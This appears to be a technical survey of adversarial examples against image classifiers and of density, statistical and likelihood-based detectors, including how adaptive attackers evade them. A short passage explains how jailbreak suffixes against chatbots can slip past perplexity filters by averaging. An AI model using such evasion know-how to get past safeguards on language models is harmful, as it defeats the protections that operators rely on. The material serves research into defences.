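# Adversarial regions as low-probability, off-manifold subspaces, and what this implies for detecting adversarial inputs

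## Adversarial inputs, the data manifold and the four properties

An adversarial example, or adversarial input, is a natural input that an attacker has changed slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong, although its true class has stayed the same. The input is usually a photograph. An image classifier uses the brightness of a photograph's pixels to assign it a label, and for most classifiers an attacker can find a change too faint for a person to notice that makes the label absurd. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) named the phenomenon in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took photographs that AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, labelled correctly, and searched for very small changes that would switch the label to a class they had chosen. AlexNet labelled every altered picture in the set they printed as an ostrich. The average change was about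 0.0065 on a scale where a pixel runs from 0 to 1, less than two of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary image file.

Random noise is far less effective than adversarial changes. Szegedy and colleagues added enough noise to MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, to make the digits hard to read, yet about half were still classified correctly. Adversarial changes roughly one-sixteenth that size reduced accuracy to zero. The direction of the change matters much more than its size, and the attacker finds that direction by search.

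*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, classifies such attacks as "evasion" and lists cases in images, speech, video, malware and network traffic. It describes designing models that resist evasion and stay accurate as an open problem. Many researchers have therefore left the classifier unchanged and put a detector in front of it, which is a rule that flags or rejects suspected adversarial inputs.

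Many detectors start from the claim that adversarial inputs lie in regions that natural data almost never reach. These regions are also said to be connected, to lie close to natural data without containing any, and to have class labels that differ from those of the natural data nearby. Whether the claim is true and whether a detector can use it are separate questions.

### Norms and budgets

"Slightly" needs a number. A greyscale MNIST image has 28 by 28 pixels, so a computer stores it as a list of 784 values, or equivalently as one point in a space of 784 dimensions. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, set out the three distances that most of the literature uses to compare an original image x with an altered image x′:

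- L0 counts the pixels that differ.
- L2 is ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.
- L∞, or the max norm, is the largest change to any single pixel.

The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest distance the attacker may move an input. The choice of norm matters. Under an L∞ budget of 0.25, all 784 pixels may shift by a quarter of the full range, which comes to an L2 distance of 7. Flipping 49 pixels from black to white is also an L2 distance of 7, but it looks very different from a faint change across the whole image.

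Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, justified the max norm by the limited precision of digital images. A file with 8 bits per pixel discards everything below 1/255 of the range, so a classifier should not react to changes smaller than that. In their best-known demonstration, they changed the label that GoogLeNet, another image classifier, gave to a photograph while changing no pixel value by more than 0.007, about the smallest step the file format can record. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, call the max norm reasonable but arbitrary, since it gives the same size to a change in one corner pixel and to the same change across the entire picture. Carlini and Wagner concede that no distance matches human perception perfectly. The definition's requirement that the true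 class stay the same therefore rests on a convention that changes below some ε do not alter what the picture shows.

A classifier's robust accuracy at a given budget is the share of test inputs that it labels correctly under every perturbation within that budget. Researchers can't try every perturbation, so they run strong attacks and measure the share of inputs that the classifier still labels correctly. This gives an upper bound on robust accuracy, which is too high if the attack is weak.

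### Three common attacks

Attacks are either untargeted, where any wrong label will do, or targeted, where the attacker picks the wrong label in advance. Most use the gradient of the classifier's loss J, a number that grows as the classifier's output moves away from the correct label y. The gradient shows, for each pixel, whether brightening or darkening it would increase the loss.

The one-step attack of Goodfellow and colleagues, the fast gradient sign method, moves every pixel by the full budget in the harmful direction:

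x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(x, y))

The fast gradient sign method is crude and takes little computation. In "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples", it made a maxout network misclassify 89.4% of MNIST test digits at ε = 0.25, and the network's average confidence in its wrong answers was 97.6%.

Iterated gradient attacks take many smaller steps, recompute the gradient after each one, and bring the result back within the budget whenever a step exceeds it. The most often mentioned are projected gradient descent (PGD) and the basic iterative method (BIM). Some versions stop as soon as the label flips, while others run for a fixed number of steps and end up far past that point.

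The optimisation attack of Carlini and Wagner fixes no budget. It looks for the nearest image that the classifier assigns to a target class t, by minimising

‖x′ − x‖² + c · max( max over i ≠ t of Z(x′)ᵢ − Z(x′)ₜ , −κ )

Here Z(x′)ᵢ is the classifier's raw score for class i, before conversion to probabilities, and the attack finds the constant c by trial. The second term measures how far the target class's score is below the highest score of any other class. It stops falling once the target's score leads by κ, the attack's confidence setting. With κ = 0, the altered image is only just classified as the target. A larger κ produces a wider margin but requires a somewhat larger change to the image. This setting matters for detection because a detector that works on examples just over the boundary may do badly on examples far beyond it.

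### The data manifold and feature space

A random point in the 784-dimensional space of MNIST-sized images almost certainly looks like static. Handwritten digits fill a tiny part of that space and vary in a limited number of ways, such as slant, thickness and loop size. Researchers usually picture them as lying on or near a curved surface of much lower dimension, called the data manifold. An input on this surface is on-manifold, and an input at some distance from it is off-manifold. If twelve numbers were enough to describe any digit, the surface would have dimension 12, and its codimension (the dimension of the whole space minus that of the surface) would be 772. There would then be 772 independent directions leading off the surface and only 12 along it.

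The surface of natural photographs is a modelling assumption, and nobody has an equation for it, but it helps explain how classifiers behave. Training examples all come from the surface, so they determine where the boundary between two classes crosses it but leave the rest of the boundary largely unconstrained. Tanay and Griffin prove a version of this for linear classifiers: if the data do not vary at all in some direction, tilting the boundary along that direction need not change the label of any data point. Classifiers also behave strangely away from the surface. When Goodfellow and colleagues fed 10,000 images of pure noise to a network trained on MNIST, it gave some digit a probability above one half for 98.35% of them.

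A neural network processes an image in layers, and each layer produces a new list of numbers, its activations. The space of possible activations is that layer's feature space. Two images with nearly identical pixels can lie far apart in the feature space of a late layer. An adversarial pair must separate at some layer, because the network gives the two images different labels. Detectors very often work in feature space for this reason. *A Unified Detection Framework for AI-Related Content and Artifacts* (2026) gives the same reason, that a small change to the input can produce abnormal patterns in deep features. *GraphRectify* (2026) reviews detectors based on hidden-layer density, distances to each class's average features, and each feature's contribution to the output. It concludes that activations hold useful signals beyond the classifier's final confidence.

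### Four properties and where they came from

The list of properties comes from Ma, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*. They picture each adversarial example as sitting inside a connected region where all points "subvert the classifier in a similar way". They call it an adversarial region or adversarial subspace. The second name is common but slightly misleading, since the region need not be flat or linear. From earlier work they collect four "known properties" of such regions:

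1. natural data hardly ever fall inside them (low probability);
2. they "span a contiguous multidimensional space";
3. they sit near the data manifold without being part of it;
4. their mix of class labels is different from the mix on the nearest stretch of the manifold.

The list soon became standard. Huang, Kroening and colleagues (2018) repeat it almost word for word in *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* and then go straight on to the detectors. The four properties came from several papers, some of which disagreed with each other, although together they read like one theory.

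The idea that adversarial examples have low probability goes back to Szegedy and colleagues, who were trying to explain how a network can do well on new test images when almost every one of them lies right beside a misclassified image. They suggested that adversarial examples have extremely low probability, so a test set almost never contains one, yet are dense, "much like the rational numbers" among the reals. They offered this as a possible explanation and said they did not know how often adversarial examples occur.

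They also wrote of low-probability "pockets" in the manifold. Here "the manifold" means the network's own mapping of the input space, which the paper's previous sentence calls "the manifold represented by the network". A reader who already knows the 2018 list could easily take it to mean the data manifold. The remark does not place adversarial examples off the surface of natural data, a claim that came later.

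Goodfellow and colleagues proposed contiguity in opposition to the comparison with the rationals. They followed a straight line from an image in the gradient-sign direction and found wrong labels in long unbroken stretches, "not in fine pockets". *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) extended this from one line to spaces of about 25 dimensions. The two views cannot both be right in their plain form. If adversarial points were spread like the rationals, no connected region made up of them would contain more than one point, and the term "adversarial region" would describe nothing. Ma and colleagues keep the low probability but not the scatter, and they already assume connectedness in their definition, so the second property adds only the word "multidimensional".

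For the third property, Ma and colleagues cite Tanay and Griffin, who reject both earlier explanations. In their account, a class boundary cuts cleanly through the data surface and extends into the empty space beyond it, where it can run so close to the data that a small step off the surface crosses it. They call their drawing of this a severe oversimplification, though a useful one. Strictly, their claim is about boundaries. It is natural to read the drawing as showing that adversarial examples themselves lie off the manifold, but that needs separate evidence. Ma and colleagues also cite Tramèr and colleagues, who found that the boundaries lie close to legitimate data in adversarial directions.

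The fourth property has no citation of its own. It nearly follows from the definition, because an adversarial example is close to an image of one class, but the classifier assigns it to another.

### Scoring a detector

Most detectors compute a score for each input and flag the input when the score passes a threshold. The detection rate is the share of adversarial inputs flagged, and the false-positive rate is the share of natural inputs flagged. Lowering the threshold raises both rates, so either one means little without the other. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, retested two detectors on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, and found that catching 70% of attacks meant flagging 40% of natural images.

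Researchers often summarize a detector's performance across all thresholds with one number, the AUC (area under the curve). It is the probability that the detector gives a random adversarial input a higher score than a random natural one. A perfect detector has an AUC of 100%, and random guessing gives 50%. An AUC well below 50% means that the detector tends to score natural inputs higher than adversarial ones. Ma and colleagues trained a detector on one-step attacks, using the classifier's uncertainty as the signal, and got an AUC of 2.65% when they tested it on a long-running iterated attack. They suggest that the iterated attack had pushed its images so far past the boundary that the classifier was more certain about them than about natural ones.

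A detector can have a high AUC and still be unusable, because AUC averages over thresholds with intolerable false-positive rates. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) instead fixes the false-positive rate first, setting the threshold on clean images for a target of 2% and then testing on equal numbers of clean and adversarial images. Testing on equal numbers makes alarms look more reliable than they would be where attacks are rare. If a detector catches 95% of attacks at that 2% rate, about 98% of its alarms on a balanced test are correct. In a service where one input in a thousand is adversarial, 100,000 inputs would produce 95 correct alarms and 1,998 false ones, so fewer than 5% of the alarms would be correct.

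All of these figures also depend on what the attacker knows. Carlini and Wagner distinguish three cases:

- An unaware attacker (their "zero-knowledge adversary") attacks the classifier without knowing that a detector exists.
- An adaptive attacker (their "perfect-knowledge adversary") knows the detector and its parameters and looks for an input that fools the classifier and passes the detector too, usually by adding the detector's score to the quantity that the attack minimises.
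- A limited-knowledge attacker knows how the defender trained the detector but has no access to it, so they train a copy, attack the copy, and hope that the result carries over.

An AUC on ready-made attacks describes the unaware attacker only.

### From a property to a detector

Suppose that one of the four properties is real. A detector built on it still needs an argument, and the argument has the same shape for all four:

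1. Adversarial inputs have the property.
2. Natural inputs, including noisy ones, lack it.
3. A defender can measure it on a single input.
4. An attacker cannot remove it cheaply.

The first premise is about all adversarial inputs, but any experiment covers only a few attacks. A trait of one-step examples may come only from the one-step method. Carlini and Wagner studied ten detectors partly to find out which traits are intrinsic to adversarial examples and which are artefacts of existing attacks. They concluded that the traits people had believed intrinsic were not.

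The second premise is easy to forget, but a detector that flags everything unusual will also flag natural photographs taken in bad light. To guard against this, Ma and colleagues make two altered copies of each natural image, one adversarial and one with random noise of the same magnitude, and count the noisy copy as natural. This is a fair control, but their protocol favors the detector by discarding every natural test image that the classifier gets wrong. Their CIFAR-10 classifier was 84.56% accurate, so about 15% of natural images never reached the detector, and those are plausibly the ones most like adversarial inputs.

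Measurement, the third premise, is a problem because the properties describe regions and distributions, while a detector receives one point. The detector has to estimate an image's true probability and its true distance from the data manifold, using a finite sample or a second model trained on natural data. An error in the estimate can look exactly like an attack.

The first three premises are enough against an attacker who doesn't know about the detector. Whether detection also works against an attacker who adapts to it depends on the fourth, which can be tested by measuring how much extra distortion the attacker must accept to evade the detector. Carlini and Wagner measured this for a detector by Grosse and colleagues, which adds an "adversarial" class to the classifier and trains it on attack examples. On MNIST, the detector caught 98.5% of the attacks made without knowledge of it. When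 the attacker took the detector into account, the attack succeeded every time, and the average L2 distance from the original image rose from 2.05 to 2.26.

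## Low probability: what it means and whether density reveals an attack

When researchers say that adversarial regions have low probability, they can mean any of three things:

- Random noise added to a natural image rarely lands in such a region.
- Natural images rarely fall in one.
- The regions take up little of the volume of the input space.

Any of these claims can hold without the others, so each needs its own evidence. A detector instead measures the density at one image, which can be ordinary even if the image lies in a region where images rarely fall.

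### Random noise rarely finds them

The claim about noise has the best support. In the MNIST experiment of Szegedy and colleagues, 51% of the digits were still classified correctly after noise with a standard deviation of 1 per pixel, but none were after adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06. They also made a fairer comparison, using noise and attacks of the same size, on three small networks that misclassified about 2% of clean test digits. Noise of 0.06 per pixel raised the error rate to between 2.2% and 2.6%. An attack of that size, computed for one of the networks, made that network misclassify every digit.

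Geometry explains most of why an image can be vulnerable to attack but robust to random noise. Suppose the class boundary near some digit is flat and its nearest point is 1.68 away, which is the L2 length of a change of 0.06 in each of 784 pixels (0.06 × √784). Noise with a standard deviation of 0.06 per pixel has about the same total length, but that length is spread over 784 independent directions, so its component toward the boundary has a standard deviation of only 0.06. To cross the boundary, that component would have to be 28 standard deviations out, which in practice never happens. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1 per pixel, the component exceeds 1.68 about one time in twenty. Tanay and Griffin give the same explanation without the numbers, arguing that a random change in a high-dimensional space is unlikely to point toward the boundary.

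But half of the space lies beyond a flat boundary, so in this example the noise keeps missing a region of infinite volume. The MNIST result is good evidence that adversarial directions are rare, but not that adversarial regions are small. How much volume a real network gives to each class has to be measured separately.

### Natural images rarely fall in them

The claim that adversarial regions have low probability largely restates the classifier's accuracy. If a network labels 98% of natural test digits correctly, then only 2% of those digits fall in regions it mislabels, which include the adversarial regions.

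Szegedy and colleagues' comparison with the rational numbers shows how natural data can so reliably miss errors that lie right beside nearly every image. Tanay and Griffin illustrate it with a toy classifier meant to tell positive numbers from negative ones, which labels every irrational number correctly and every rational number incorrectly. A number picked at random from the real line is irrational with probability 1, so the classifier gets a perfect score on any random test. But an attacker can get the wrong label by rounding π to 3.14159, and can make the change as small as they like by keeping more digits.

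This proves only that the situation is possible. Tanay and Griffin ask why a deep network would learn such a strange rule, and they note that Szegedy and colleagues offered only the general suggestion that deep networks are highly non-linear. The rational numbers are also a poor mathematical match for adversarial regions because they have zero volume. A neural network's scores change continuously with its input, so if a wrong class clearly scores highest at one image, it also scores highest throughout some small ball around that image. Adversarial regions may therefore be small, but they must have some volume.

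### A rare region need not have a low density

Density is probability per unit volume, so a region's probability is its average density multiplied by its volume. Natural data may rarely fall in a region because the density there is low or because the region is tiny. For example, a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 falls between 0.500 and 0.501 one time in a thousand, so that interval is a low-probability region. But the density there is 1, the same as everywhere else between 0 and 1, so a density detector would not flag 0.5005.

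A density detector therefore also requires that adversarial images have lower density than natural ones under an estimate the defender can compute. Nobody knows the true density of natural photographs, so the detector's accuracy depends on that estimate.

### Kernel density in the last hidden layer

Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, estimated density from the training images. They worked in the feature space of the network's last hidden layer, where they expected each class to form a simpler shape than it does among raw pixels. Their detector takes the label t that the classifier has given to an image x, and measures how close x lies to the training images with that label:

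K(x) = (1/|Xₜ|) · Σ exp( −‖φ(x) − φ(xᵢ)‖² / σ² ), summed over the training images xᵢ in Xₜ

Here φ(x) is the list of last-layer activations for x, Xₜ is the set of training images of class t, and |Xₜ| is their number. The bandwidth σ controls how fast a training image's contribution fades with distance. One at distance σ contributes 0.37, one at 2σ contributes 0.018 and one at 3σ about 0.0001, so only close neighbours contribute much. If σ is too small, the estimate has a spike at every training image with gaps between them, and if it is too large, the estimate blurs dense and sparse regions together.

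Without the minus sign in the exponent, an image would score higher the further it lay from the training data. Carlini and Wagner omit the sign from their formula, which must be a mistake, because the rule they give next flags images with low scores.

Feinman and colleagues knew that density could not detect every attack. The detector works when an attack moves an image far from all training data of the wrong class, because the density there is low, but the density may look normal if the image ends up close to that data. They observed this on a few MNIST digits by computing the density at each step of the basic iterative method. The density under the true class fell, the density under the wrong class rose, and the two curves usually crossed near the step where the label flipped. The detector uses only the density under the label the classifier chose, so an attack that continues after the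 flip can raise that density back toward normal.

For the harder cases they added a second signal, the classifier's uncertainty. They ran each image through the network 50 times, each time switching off a random selection of its units (a technique called dropout), and measured how much the outputs varied. A logistic regression then combined density and uncertainty into one score. On CIFAR-10 they got these results:

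| Attack | Density lower than the original image's | Density lower than an equally noisy copy's | AUC, density and uncertainty combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign method | 70.1% | 69.6% | 72.23% |
| Basic iterative method, stopped at the boundary | 76.4% | 76.8% | 81.05% |
| Basic iterative method, run well past the boundary | 98.8% | 99.1% | 95.41% |
| Saliency-map attack (changes a few pixels a lot) | 91.5% | 89.6% | 91.52% |
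| Carlini and Wagner's attack, L0 version | 92.4% | 90.4% | 92.17% |

Across all the attacks, a logistic regression combining density and uncertainty reached an AUC of 92.59% on MNIST, 85.54% on CIFAR-10 and 90.20% on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers. It had been trained on examples of the same attacks. The table's comparison with noisy copies is more informative, because random noise of equal size did not lower the density nearly as much as the attacks did, so the detector was picking up more than damage to the image.

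Carlini and Wagner found nearly the opposite. For each CIFAR-10 test image, they found the closest adversarial image they could and compared the densities of the two. The adversarial image had the higher density 80% of the time, so a rule that flags low density would tend to flag the original photograph and miss the attack. They concluded that the detector cannot work on CIFAR-10.

The two experiments differ in both the attack and the classifier. Feinman and colleagues used the version of the attack that changes as few pixels as possible, and it moved CIFAR-10 images an average L2 distance of 2.70. Carlini and Wagner minimised L2 distance directly, and they report an average of 0.169 for an undefended CIFAR-10 network, about one-sixteenth as far. Carlini and Wagner's classifier was also more accurate, at 91.5% against 82.6%. Neither paper shows which difference caused the property to reverse,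 but the reversal shows that it does not hold for adversarial examples in general.

On MNIST the detector caught Carlini and Wagner's attack, although an attacker who knows about the detector can evade it there too by making a larger change to the image. Carlini and Wagner suspect that the detector does well on digits because it is effectively a nearest-neighbour classifier running on the network's features, a kind of classifier already known to resist attack on MNIST. Kernel density depends on how closely neighbours surround an image, while local intrinsic dimensionality, which Ma and colleagues introduced for detecting attacks, depends on how fast the number of neighbours grows with distance.

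### Testing a whole batch

A defender who can't tell whether a single image is adversarial may still be able to detect an attack by examining a hundred images together. Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017), in *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*, used an established statistical test to check whether a set of suspicious inputs came from the same distribution as a set of known natural ones. The same paper also proposed the extra "adversarial" class.

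The test uses a quantity called the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD. In principle, one looks for the function whose average differs most between the two sets. With a kernel, a formula for the similarity of two inputs, the calculation becomes simple:

MMD² = (average similarity within set A) + (average similarity within set B) − 2 × (average similarity between A and B)

If the sets come from one distribution, inputs from different sets are as similar as inputs from the same set, and the MMD is close to zero. To set a threshold, the tester repeatedly pools the two sets, splits them at random and recomputes the MMD. If the real split gives a larger value than 95% of the random ones, the tester concludes that the sets come from different distributions. The false-positive rate is then about 5% per batch.

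Grosse and colleagues gave a short argument that detection had to work eventually. If adversarial inputs had the same distribution as the training data, the classifier would classify them correctly, but it doesn't. This argument establishes a difference but reveals very little about its size or nature. By the same argument, the natural test images that a classifier gets wrong differ as a group from the ones it gets right, yet none of them need be improbable.

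In their experiments on MNIST, Android malware and medical data, 50 adversarial inputs were usually enough for the test to detect an attack in all 200 repetitions. Ten were enough for an attack on a support vector machine (a simpler type of classifier), while the saliency-map attack on a neural network took at least 100. The test never detected a decision-tree attack that changed one pixel on average. Harmless changes could also produce a large MMD. The MMD between the training digits and digits under a strong fast gradient sign attack was 0.603. Lowering the resolution of the digits gave 2.159, and mirroring them gave 0.306, slightly more than a weaker fast gradient sign attack.

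Carlini and Wagner repeated the test with their own attack. The test did not detect 100 adversarial MNIST digits, and on CIFAR-10 it failed with 10,000 images, the entire test set. They took this as a sign that statistical tests would need significant changes to detect adversarial examples at all.

Gao, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Maximum Mean Discrepancy Test is Aware of Adversarial Attacks*, reproduced the failure and explained it. The earlier tests used a Gaussian kernel on raw pixels with an untuned bandwidth, which compares images the same way everywhere instead of concentrating on where the two distributions differ. The shuffling step also assumes that the inputs are independent, which is false if, say, an attacker makes four adversarial images from each photograph. Their replacement, SAMMD, computes similarity mainly from the classifier's late-layer features, tunes the kernel to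 the data, and replaces the shuffling with a resampling method that remains valid when inputs are dependent. With batches of 500 images and an L∞ budget of 8/255, it detected six kinds of attack more often than the other valid tests they tried.

Adversarial and natural batches have different distributions, and Carlini and Wagner's test failed because its kernel was weak. But the difference is easiest to detect in the classifier's features, where some difference is guaranteed because the classifier mislabels the adversarial images. SAMMD doesn't show that the images themselves are improbable.

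Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *USAD*, went after the large batches that SAMMD needs. MMD mostly compares where two distributions are centred. They found that adversarial batches often have almost the same centre as natural ones in feature space but a clearly different spread, so they built a test from two measures of spread:

- The variance discrepancy compares how widely the features of each batch scatter. For each batch, it takes the average similarity of an image to itself minus the average similarity between different images, and then squares the difference between the two batches.
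- The perturbation-based covariance discrepancy adds random noise to each image several times, records how the features move, and compares those patterns of movement between the batches. The idea is that adversarial images, which tend to lie near a class boundary, respond less stably to noise.

USAD combines the two, giving less weight to whatever they have in common. The table below gives its results on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 4/255, as the share of batches that each test flagged:

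| Batch | SAMMD | Variance discrepancy alone | USAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 images, all adversarial | 0.292 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 10 images, all adversarial, attacker knows the test | not reported | 0.186 | 0.818 |
| 50 images, 80% of them clean | 0.052 | 0.778 | 0.350 |
| 50 images, all clean (false alarms) | 0.040 | 0.060 | 0.038 |

This is a big improvement on needing hundreds of images, and it overturns Carlini and Wagner's pessimism about statistical tests whenever attacks arrive together. The variance measure is better at finding a few adversarial images in a mostly clean batch, but an attacker who knows about it can suppress it far more easily than the combination.

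USAD tests whole batches, so it can't identify which images in a flagged batch are adversarial. It also misses most attacks when four-fifths of a batch of 50 is clean. If one input in a thousand is adversarial, a batch of ten that contains an attack will normally be even cleaner, with only one adversarial image. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that USAD tests for any change in distribution, so a harmless change in the incoming images may also trigger it.

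### Likelihood from generative models

A generative model learns to produce images like the ones it trained on, and some kinds can also compute how likely any given image is. That seems to be exactly what a density detector needs. Song, Nowozin and colleagues (2017), in *PixelDefend*, used a model called PixelCNN, which works through an image row by row and predicts each pixel value from the ones before it. The likelihood of the whole image is the product of all these predictions:

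p(X) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) · …

Such products are extremely small, so researchers usually quote bits per dimension, which is −log₂ p(X) divided by the number of values in the image. A lower figure means a more likely image. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, so a difference of 0.01 bits per dimension adds up to about 31 bits, or a factor of nearly two billion in likelihood. Small changes spread over many pixels can therefore change the likelihood enormously.

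Song and colleagues turned the score into a detector by ranking each new image against the N training images. If T of them are no more likely than the new image, its p-value is (T + 1)/(N + 1), and a very small p-value marks the image as suspicious. The method needs no examples of attacks and no access to the classifier. Every attack they tried systematically lowered the likelihood of CIFAR-10 images, with changes of at most 8 brightness levels out of 255. The test worked best on the fast gradient sign and basic iterative methods. Its results were less clear for Carlini and Wagner's attack and for DeepFool, another attack that looks for the nearest point across the boundary.

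Random noise also lowered the likelihood. Noise of up to 8 levels reduced the classifier's accuracy only from 92% to 87%, while the fast gradient sign method at the same budget reduced it to 15% and the basic iterative method to zero. Yet PixelCNN placed both the noisy and the adversarial images outside the training distribution. This failure differs from the one in kernel density. Low likelihood is a strong signal that something has disturbed the pixels, but the cause could be an old camera rather than an attacker.

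Song and colleagues also used PixelCNN to repair images before classification, by moving each pixel to the most likely value within a small range. On CIFAR-10 they reported 70% accuracy against their strongest attack, up from 32% for the best earlier defence they tested. A stronger attack in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) later cut accuracy with this defence, called PixelDefend, to 9%.

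Song and colleagues also found that PixelCNN was good at detecting changes that made an image less likely but much worse at detecting changes that made it likelier. A year later, *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018) showed that this was a serious weakness. They trained a generative model called Glow on CIFAR-10, which contains animals and vehicles, and then gave it house numbers from SVHN. Glow scored the CIFAR-10 test images at 3.464 bits per dimension and the house numbers at 2.389. Over the 3,072 values in an image, the gap is about 3,300 bits, so under the model a typical house number was about 2³³⁰⁰ times likelier than a typical photograph of the kind it had trained on.

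The same reversal occurred with PixelCNN and with a third type of model, the variational autoencoder. It also occurred when models were trained on FashionMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes, and assigned higher density to handwritten digits. It did not occur when Glow was trained on house numbers and tested on CIFAR-10. For one simplified version of Glow, Nalisnick and colleagues could explain the gap through the data's means and variances. Roughly, house numbers vary less than CIFAR-10 pictures and fall within the range those pictures cover.

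That would also explain PixelDefend's results. Noise makes pixels harder to predict from their neighbours and so lowers the likelihood, while a plain, smooth picture is easy to predict and gets a high likelihood whatever it shows. A picture of a house number would therefore tend to pass PixelDefend's test for CIFAR-10 images, with a higher likelihood than most CIFAR-10 images get.

### Why a high density can mean so little

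Part of the trouble is that density depends on how one describes the data. When a smooth, invertible map turns a variable x into a new variable z, the densities are related by

p(z) = p(x) · |dx/dz|

Suppose that x follows the standard bell curve. Its density is 0.399 at x = 0 and 0.0044 at x = 3, so the point 3 looks about 90 times less likely. Now let z = F(x), where F is the cumulative distribution function of x, meaning that F(x) is the probability of a value no larger than x. The slope dz/dx of this function is the density p(x) itself, so dx/dz is 1/p(x), and the formula gives

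p(z) = p(x) · 1/p(x) = 1

Every point now has a density of 1. The map loses no information, since x can be recovered from z, but a density detector working on z could not distinguish x = 0 from x = 3. The map does not change the probabilities of regions. A value of x above 3 occurs about 0.13% of the time, and so does the corresponding z above 0.9987.

The same trick works for any continuous variable, and a version of it works in many dimensions. An image therefore has no single density. Kernel density in a network's last layer and generative likelihood over raw pixels are based on different descriptions of the same picture, so they measure different things and may well disagree about which images are unlikely.

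The choice of coordinates can't be the whole explanation. PixelCNN assigns probabilities to the 256 brightness levels a pixel can have, so its likelihoods don't depend on that choice, but it still assigns higher likelihoods to images of house numbers. A second calculation, which needs no change of variables, helps explain this.

A standard Gaussian distribution in 3,072 dimensions, one for each value in a CIFAR-10 image, has a density at point x proportional to exp(−‖x‖²/2), which is highest at the origin. The squared distance of a random sample from the origin is the sum of the squares of 3,072 standard normal values. Each square averages 1, so the squared distance is close to 3,072 and the distance is close to √3072 ≈ 55. The standard deviation of the distance is only about 0.7, and fewer than one sample in a trillion falls within a radius of 50. The density at the origin is about e¹⁵³⁶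 times the density at radius 55, a factor with more than 660 digits, but samples essentially never fall near the origin because there is so much more volume around radius 55 that it outweighs the lower density.

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) offered this explanation for their earlier results in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*. If the Gaussian is centred on a plain grey picture, that picture has the highest density, but samples look like static. Similarly, a model trained on pictures of clothes gave an all-black picture the highest density of anything they tested, but never generated one. They argued that a detector should check whether an input's likelihood is typical, meaning close to the average for the training data, and treat a likelihood far above that average as just as suspicious as one far below it. Their test, which can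 be applied to single inputs or batches, succeeded on many of the difficult pairs of datasets, but the results for a given pair varied drastically between generative models.

It is doubtful that testing for typicality helps against small adversarial changes. In the Gaussian example, moving a typical point at radius 55.4 a distance of 2 at right angles to the radius only increases its radius to 55.44. Its likelihood is still typical, though the step may have crossed a class boundary. The test catches images that are too simple or too noisy overall, but an attacker doesn't need to make an image either of these if some harmful direction barely changes the likelihood.

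Other researchers have tried to correct the likelihood itself. One popular fix divides it by the likelihood under a second model, trained on altered images, to cancel out the effect of a picture's general plainness. *Multiscale Score Matching for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2020) lists an AUC of 93.0% for such a ratio at telling CIFAR-10 from house numbers, and reports better results with its own method, which uses the slope of the log density at several noise levels. But *Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection on Deep Probabilistic Generative Models* (2021) found that changing the brightness of the house numbers alone moved one likelihood ratio's AUC from 99.5% for very dark pictures to 31.2% for very bright ones. These tests all compare pictures of different things. An attacked picture of a frog still shows a frog, so a method's success at separating frogs from house numbers does not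 establish that it can detect the attack.

### Perplexity filters for text

With text, a defender can measure probability directly. A language model assigns a probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) given the tokens before it, and these multiply to give the probability of the whole passage. The usual summary is perplexity:

perplexity = exp( −(1/n) · Σ log p(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁) ), summed over the n tokens wᵢ

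A perplexity of 20 means that, on average, each token was about as hard for the model to predict as a choice among 20 equally likely ones. Some attacks on chatbots search token by token for a string that makes the chatbot comply with a request it would otherwise refuse. The search selects tokens only for their effect on the chatbot, so the string usually looks like gibberish and has a very high perplexity. A perplexity filter blocks any prompt whose perplexity is above a threshold.

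Averaging can hide an attack from a perplexity filter. Suppose an attacker appends 20 tokens of gibberish with a perplexity of 10,000 to 180 tokens of ordinary prose with a perplexity of 20. The perplexity of the whole prompt is only about 37, which many benign prompts would exceed. A filter that scores the text in windows of 20 tokens would measure 10,000 in the last window. But perplexity varies more across short windows than across whole prompts, and a long prompt contains many windows that could each trigger a false alarm.

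The threshold of a perplexity filter sets both its detection rate and its false-positive rate, and both also depend on who uses the system. Harmless code, serial numbers, misspelled text and languages the model has seen little of can all have high perplexity, so a threshold set on polished English will block more of them than the defender planned. Attacks written in fluent language get through the filter because their perplexity is no higher than an honest request's.

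## Contiguity: scattered pockets or large connected regions

A region that natural data rarely reach could be a tiny pocket, a thin sheet or a large connected block of the input space, and the difference matters for detection. One popular kind of detector perturbs the input slightly, or the network, and flags the input if the classifier's answer changes. This works if adversarial images lie in small pockets or just inside a decision boundary, but not if an attacker can reach the middle of a large region.

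Every clearly misclassified image has at least a small ball of misclassified images around it. We need evidence to determine how far the misclassified region extends beyond that ball, and in how many directions.

### Long stretches of wrong labels

To test the idea of fine pockets, Goodfellow and colleagues took an MNIST image of a 4, added the gradient-sign pattern multiplied by ε, and recorded the network's raw score for each of the ten digits as they varied ε from negative to positive values. The scores followed straight-line segments. The network classified the image as a 4 only in a narrow range around the original image, and the wrong labels were stable over wide ranges of ε.

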